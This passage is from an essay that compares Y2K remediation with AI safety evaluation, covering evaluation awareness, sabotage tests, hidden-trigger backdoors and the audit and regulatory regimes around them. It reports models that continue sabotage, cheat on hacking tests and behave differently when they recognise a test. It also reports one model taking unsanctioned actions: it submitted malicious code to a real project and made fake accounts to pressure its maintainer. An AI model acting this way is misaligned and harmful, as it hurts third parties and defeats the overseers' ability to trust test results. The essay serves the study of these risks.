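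Few owners of systems affected by Y2K had records that good, and even with those records, the first search covered too few places. Finding similar incidents among customers would be harder because their records are spread across many companies.

AI has one advantage, because its users could share more of the testing. The National Academies' study of the US Air Force describes bases checking every embedded chip themselves, even when another base had the same equipment, because the Air Force treated each chip as unique. But copies of an AI model are identical, so one thorough test of the model could serve everyone who uses it, although each user would still have to test what they had built around it.

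### Tests that a model can recognize

Setting a clock forward was a good test because a program could not detect that the date was false. To test an AI model for dangerous behaviour, researchers have to build a situation in which it could misbehave and hope that it acts as it would in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had models play research assistants inside a leading AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They found that two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, could distinguish such tests from real use.

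In later tests, AISI found no model that began sabotage unprompted. When testers gave the models a sabotage attempt already under way, Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be safer, or it may be better at recognizing the test. AISI cites models' growing ability to recognize tests, known as evaluation awareness, as a reason for caution. METR (2026) had warned in March that this ability might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

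Anthropic now measures a model's awareness of being tested. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

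The direction matters a great deal. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If it would have behaved well in some of them only because it recognized them, those tests are no evidence about real use. The table gives the highest failure rate in real use that would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a clean record in the rest:

| Share of tests that the model recognizes and behaves well for | Tests that count as evidence | Highest compatible failure rate |
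|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

The 43% row is only an illustration, because a model can recognize a test and make a choice that has nothing to do with hiding bad behaviour. Even at that level, the tests lose only a modest amount of their usefulness. They become nearly useless only when the model recognizes almost all of them, or exactly the ones that matter. But even the 0.3% in the top row would be a high rate for a widely used model. A model's behaviour also varies from run to run, so a single test can't settle what it will do, as a clock test could for a program at midnight.

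Recognizing tests would do no harm if models behaved the same way whether or not they thought they were being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution, the document of principles it uses in training.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but no harm followed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds,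 that its targets were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model thought nobody real was involved. This seems right, since Y2K testers did not ignore a crash just because it happened on a spare machine.

In a separate analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models were no more likely to do so than others. Y2K testers who set a factory controller's clock forward didn't have this problem, because the controller couldn't look for the answers.

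### A rule needs a right answer

The British definition of Y2K conformity worked because people agreed on the correct output, such as seven years for the length of a loan from 1998 to 2005. Much of what people ask of AI models has no agreed answer, and users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release responded well to it. A conformity rule for AI would probably have to cover narrower matters, such as a ban on entering computer systems outside the assigned task.

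Even for a narrow rule, testers need to check what the model does, because its answers about the rule can be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

Y2K buyers relied heavily on suppliers' assurances. The National Academies found that manufacturers' compliance statements did little to reduce the Air Force's uncertainty. Manufacturers warned in these statements that a compliant component could still fail when connected to others. When Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi ran a two-day test in May 1999, even systems certified as compliant had date problems.

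An AI developer's certificate would have the same weakness. The developer can test the model, but the customer adds instructions, data and tools, any of which may change how the model behaves. Someone would have to test the finished product from end to end, as US agencies did before 2000.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American, for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, that the field needs stronger, shared standards for building and securing test environments. Such standards might prevent another accidental break-in, but people would still have to agree on what counts as passing a test.

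### Repairs that may only hide the fault

A programmer could repair a Y2K fault by changing the faulty lines of code and then read the corrected code. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is usually no faulty line to find. Developers can instead retrain the model, go back to an earlier version or withdraw it.

Reverting to an earlier version of a model is the closest option to a Y2K repair, because the earlier version has a track record. This worked for GPT-4o because the earlier version did not have the fault. It would not fix a defect present in every version, and customers may rely on abilities that the earlier version lacks.

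Retraining can change behaviour without removing its cause. In the experiments with a hidden date trigger, the harmful behaviour survived ordinary safety training. The latest apparent improvement may have the same problem. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the newer models behave better because they recognise tests, part of the improvement will disappear when they are used outside the laboratory.

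Withdrawing a model stops it, at least for customers who reach it over the internet. But for those customers, withdrawal has the same effect as a failure, so if a developer withdraws the model from everyone at once, the repair itself causes a synchronized failure. Staged release limits the damage from a bad patch, but it does not help when the product is already in use everywhere. The consequences of withdrawal then depend on whether customers can manage without the model.

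### Managing without the model

In 2000, people could often do a computer's work by hand because they had done it that way before. Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected 29 February and was down for about ten hours. GAO reports that other ways of checking were available, and the state thought it unlikely that anyone had gone without care.

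The Air Force was less ready than it should have been. Its existing plans for continuing operations covered single units, paid little attention to how units depended on one another, and had such low priority that some bases could not find theirs. In most cases, the backup was going back to pen and paper.

Pen and paper may be a poorer fallback for AI than it was for Y2K. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, expects that making AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it. After a firm has done that, the staff who could do the work without AI may have forgotten how, or left. Their skills would fade slowly while the systems worked well, so nobody would have a reason to notice. A second AI supplier helps if the first has an outage, but helps less if both models make the same mistake.

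Planning for failure is the easiest Y2K method to apply to AI models, because it doesn't require anyone to know what will trigger the failure. A hospital or bank can switch off its AI systems for a day and see what stops working. This slows work and may lead to mistakes, but it shows how much the organization depends on those systems. Because the models are off, they can't distort the result by behaving differently when tested, as they could in a safety test.

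### Auditors and deadlines

In the 1990s, British auditors got boards to act on Y2K because companies need auditors to approve their accounts. American law mostly offered protection from lawsuits. The disclosure act of 1998 gave firms limited protection when they shared what they knew, and the Y2K Act of July 1999 gave organizations a defence in court if they could prove they had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to repair faults beforehand.

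New state AI laws rely more on compulsion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

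These deadlines are too slow to stop a synchronized failure. OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday and restored the old version by about Tuesday. If the law had covered that fault, a report would have been due a day after the fix in New York and nearly two weeks after it in California. Such reports can still help other developers avoid the same fault, as the Y2K bulletins did. But somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it, and no deadline would have helped during the seven months when nobody knew about Anthropic's January break-in.

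Illinois's audits look more like the pressure that worked before 2000, but their value will depend on the auditors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that September to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.

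Outside reviewers may have access to evidence that the public doesn't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to take METR's word for how strong that evidence was. Some Y2K owners also kept their test results from competitors, though a list of faulty pumps would have done little to help a competitor build better ones.

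Gyges is right that METR lacks an auditor's power, but wrong to suggest that this makes such a check worthless. Anthropic found the January break-in only because staff had to collect transcripts to show METR, which made them look at the records again.

The state laws may not last in their present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thinks the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to another critic that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

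### Early work and unchecked alarm

People who worry about AI sometimes cite Y2K as proof that the world can recognize a technical danger and coordinate in time. GAO's review supports this view. GAO credits Congress, the administration, the agencies, the states and private firms, and concludes that critical services could have been disrupted if any of them had not taken the problem seriously. For later projects, it recommends attention from top managers, complete inventories, independent reviews, better testing and contingency plans.

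Much of this evidence came from people who had run the programme. They are well placed to know what made the work easier, but less well placed to judge how much of it was necessary. GAO held a meeting with 22 participants and collected formal lessons from nine agencies, but it did not assess whether those lessons were valid.

Coordination was also easier before 2000. An owner who doubted the warnings could set a spare machine's clock forward and see whether it failed. Repairs were mostly a one-time expense, and no company gained from a competitor's payroll system staying broken. An AI developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, and will face the same choice with the next model.

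Y2K also showed that alarm wastes money when nobody is allowed to question it. The National Academies describe senior Air Force officers who would accept no Y2K risk. Staff spent days answering questions about systems that everyone had ranked as unimportant, and whose users would have switched to pencil and paper if they failed. The audit agency's position was "If it's got power, check it." One unit had to find out whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant. One of its members said the work had wasted ten months of their life.

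The law contributed to this because officers feared they might have to prove "due diligence" in court. Nobody had defined the term, so the safest course was to check everything. A vague duty to make AI safe could likewise lead firms to scrutinize a spelling checker as closely as an agent that can move a bank's money. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought the larger question was who bears responsibility when businesses release AI agents into general use. A clear answer would help, particularly if it let firms concentrate on the few systems that could do serious harm.

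Quiggin blames the waste partly on the lack of disagreement. Most Australian daily newspapers ran regular columns on the bug, but he could name only one regular sceptical commentator besides himself. Australia's federal government spent more than A$500 million, then accounted for it in a 17-page report and a press release that did not try to compare costs and benefits. Quiggin proposes an official sceptic and a proper evaluation afterwards. Both would cost little to build into AI policy from the start.

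For AI, it would make sense to appoint two kinds of sceptic, one to argue that a feared danger is exaggerated and the other to argue that a reassuring test result is wrong. Both should have to write down their predictions first. Anthropic's thresholds are somewhat similar, because they set out in advance what level of ability calls for stronger precautions. But people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, yet finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. There may have been good reasons for the revision, but a threshold is a weaker test of predictions if the company that set it can change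 it.

### Why was the risk low?

After Y2K, people argued over whether the New Year was quiet because of repairs or because the danger had been small, and a similar question now applies to AI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training would have stopped them. METR thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic did not make public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

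This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on what the models could not yet do. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew some of its confidence from the model already being in public use. Skorburg makes the related argument that today's agents are too unreliable for a takeover, but that this protection will not last.

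If earlier models have a good record mainly because their abilities were limited, that record is weak evidence about the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. Quiggin's argument from the quiet months of 1999 had the same gap, because some systems would not have to handle dates in 2000 until that year began.

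Y2K researchers had no unrepaired large banks to study, but AI researchers can run the same model with and without its safeguards, or compare it with a copy from before its safety training. The models in the 2026 break-ins were being tested without their usual safeguards against hacking, so repeating those tests with the safeguards on would provide a comparison. The effect of safety training would be harder to measure, since a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test.
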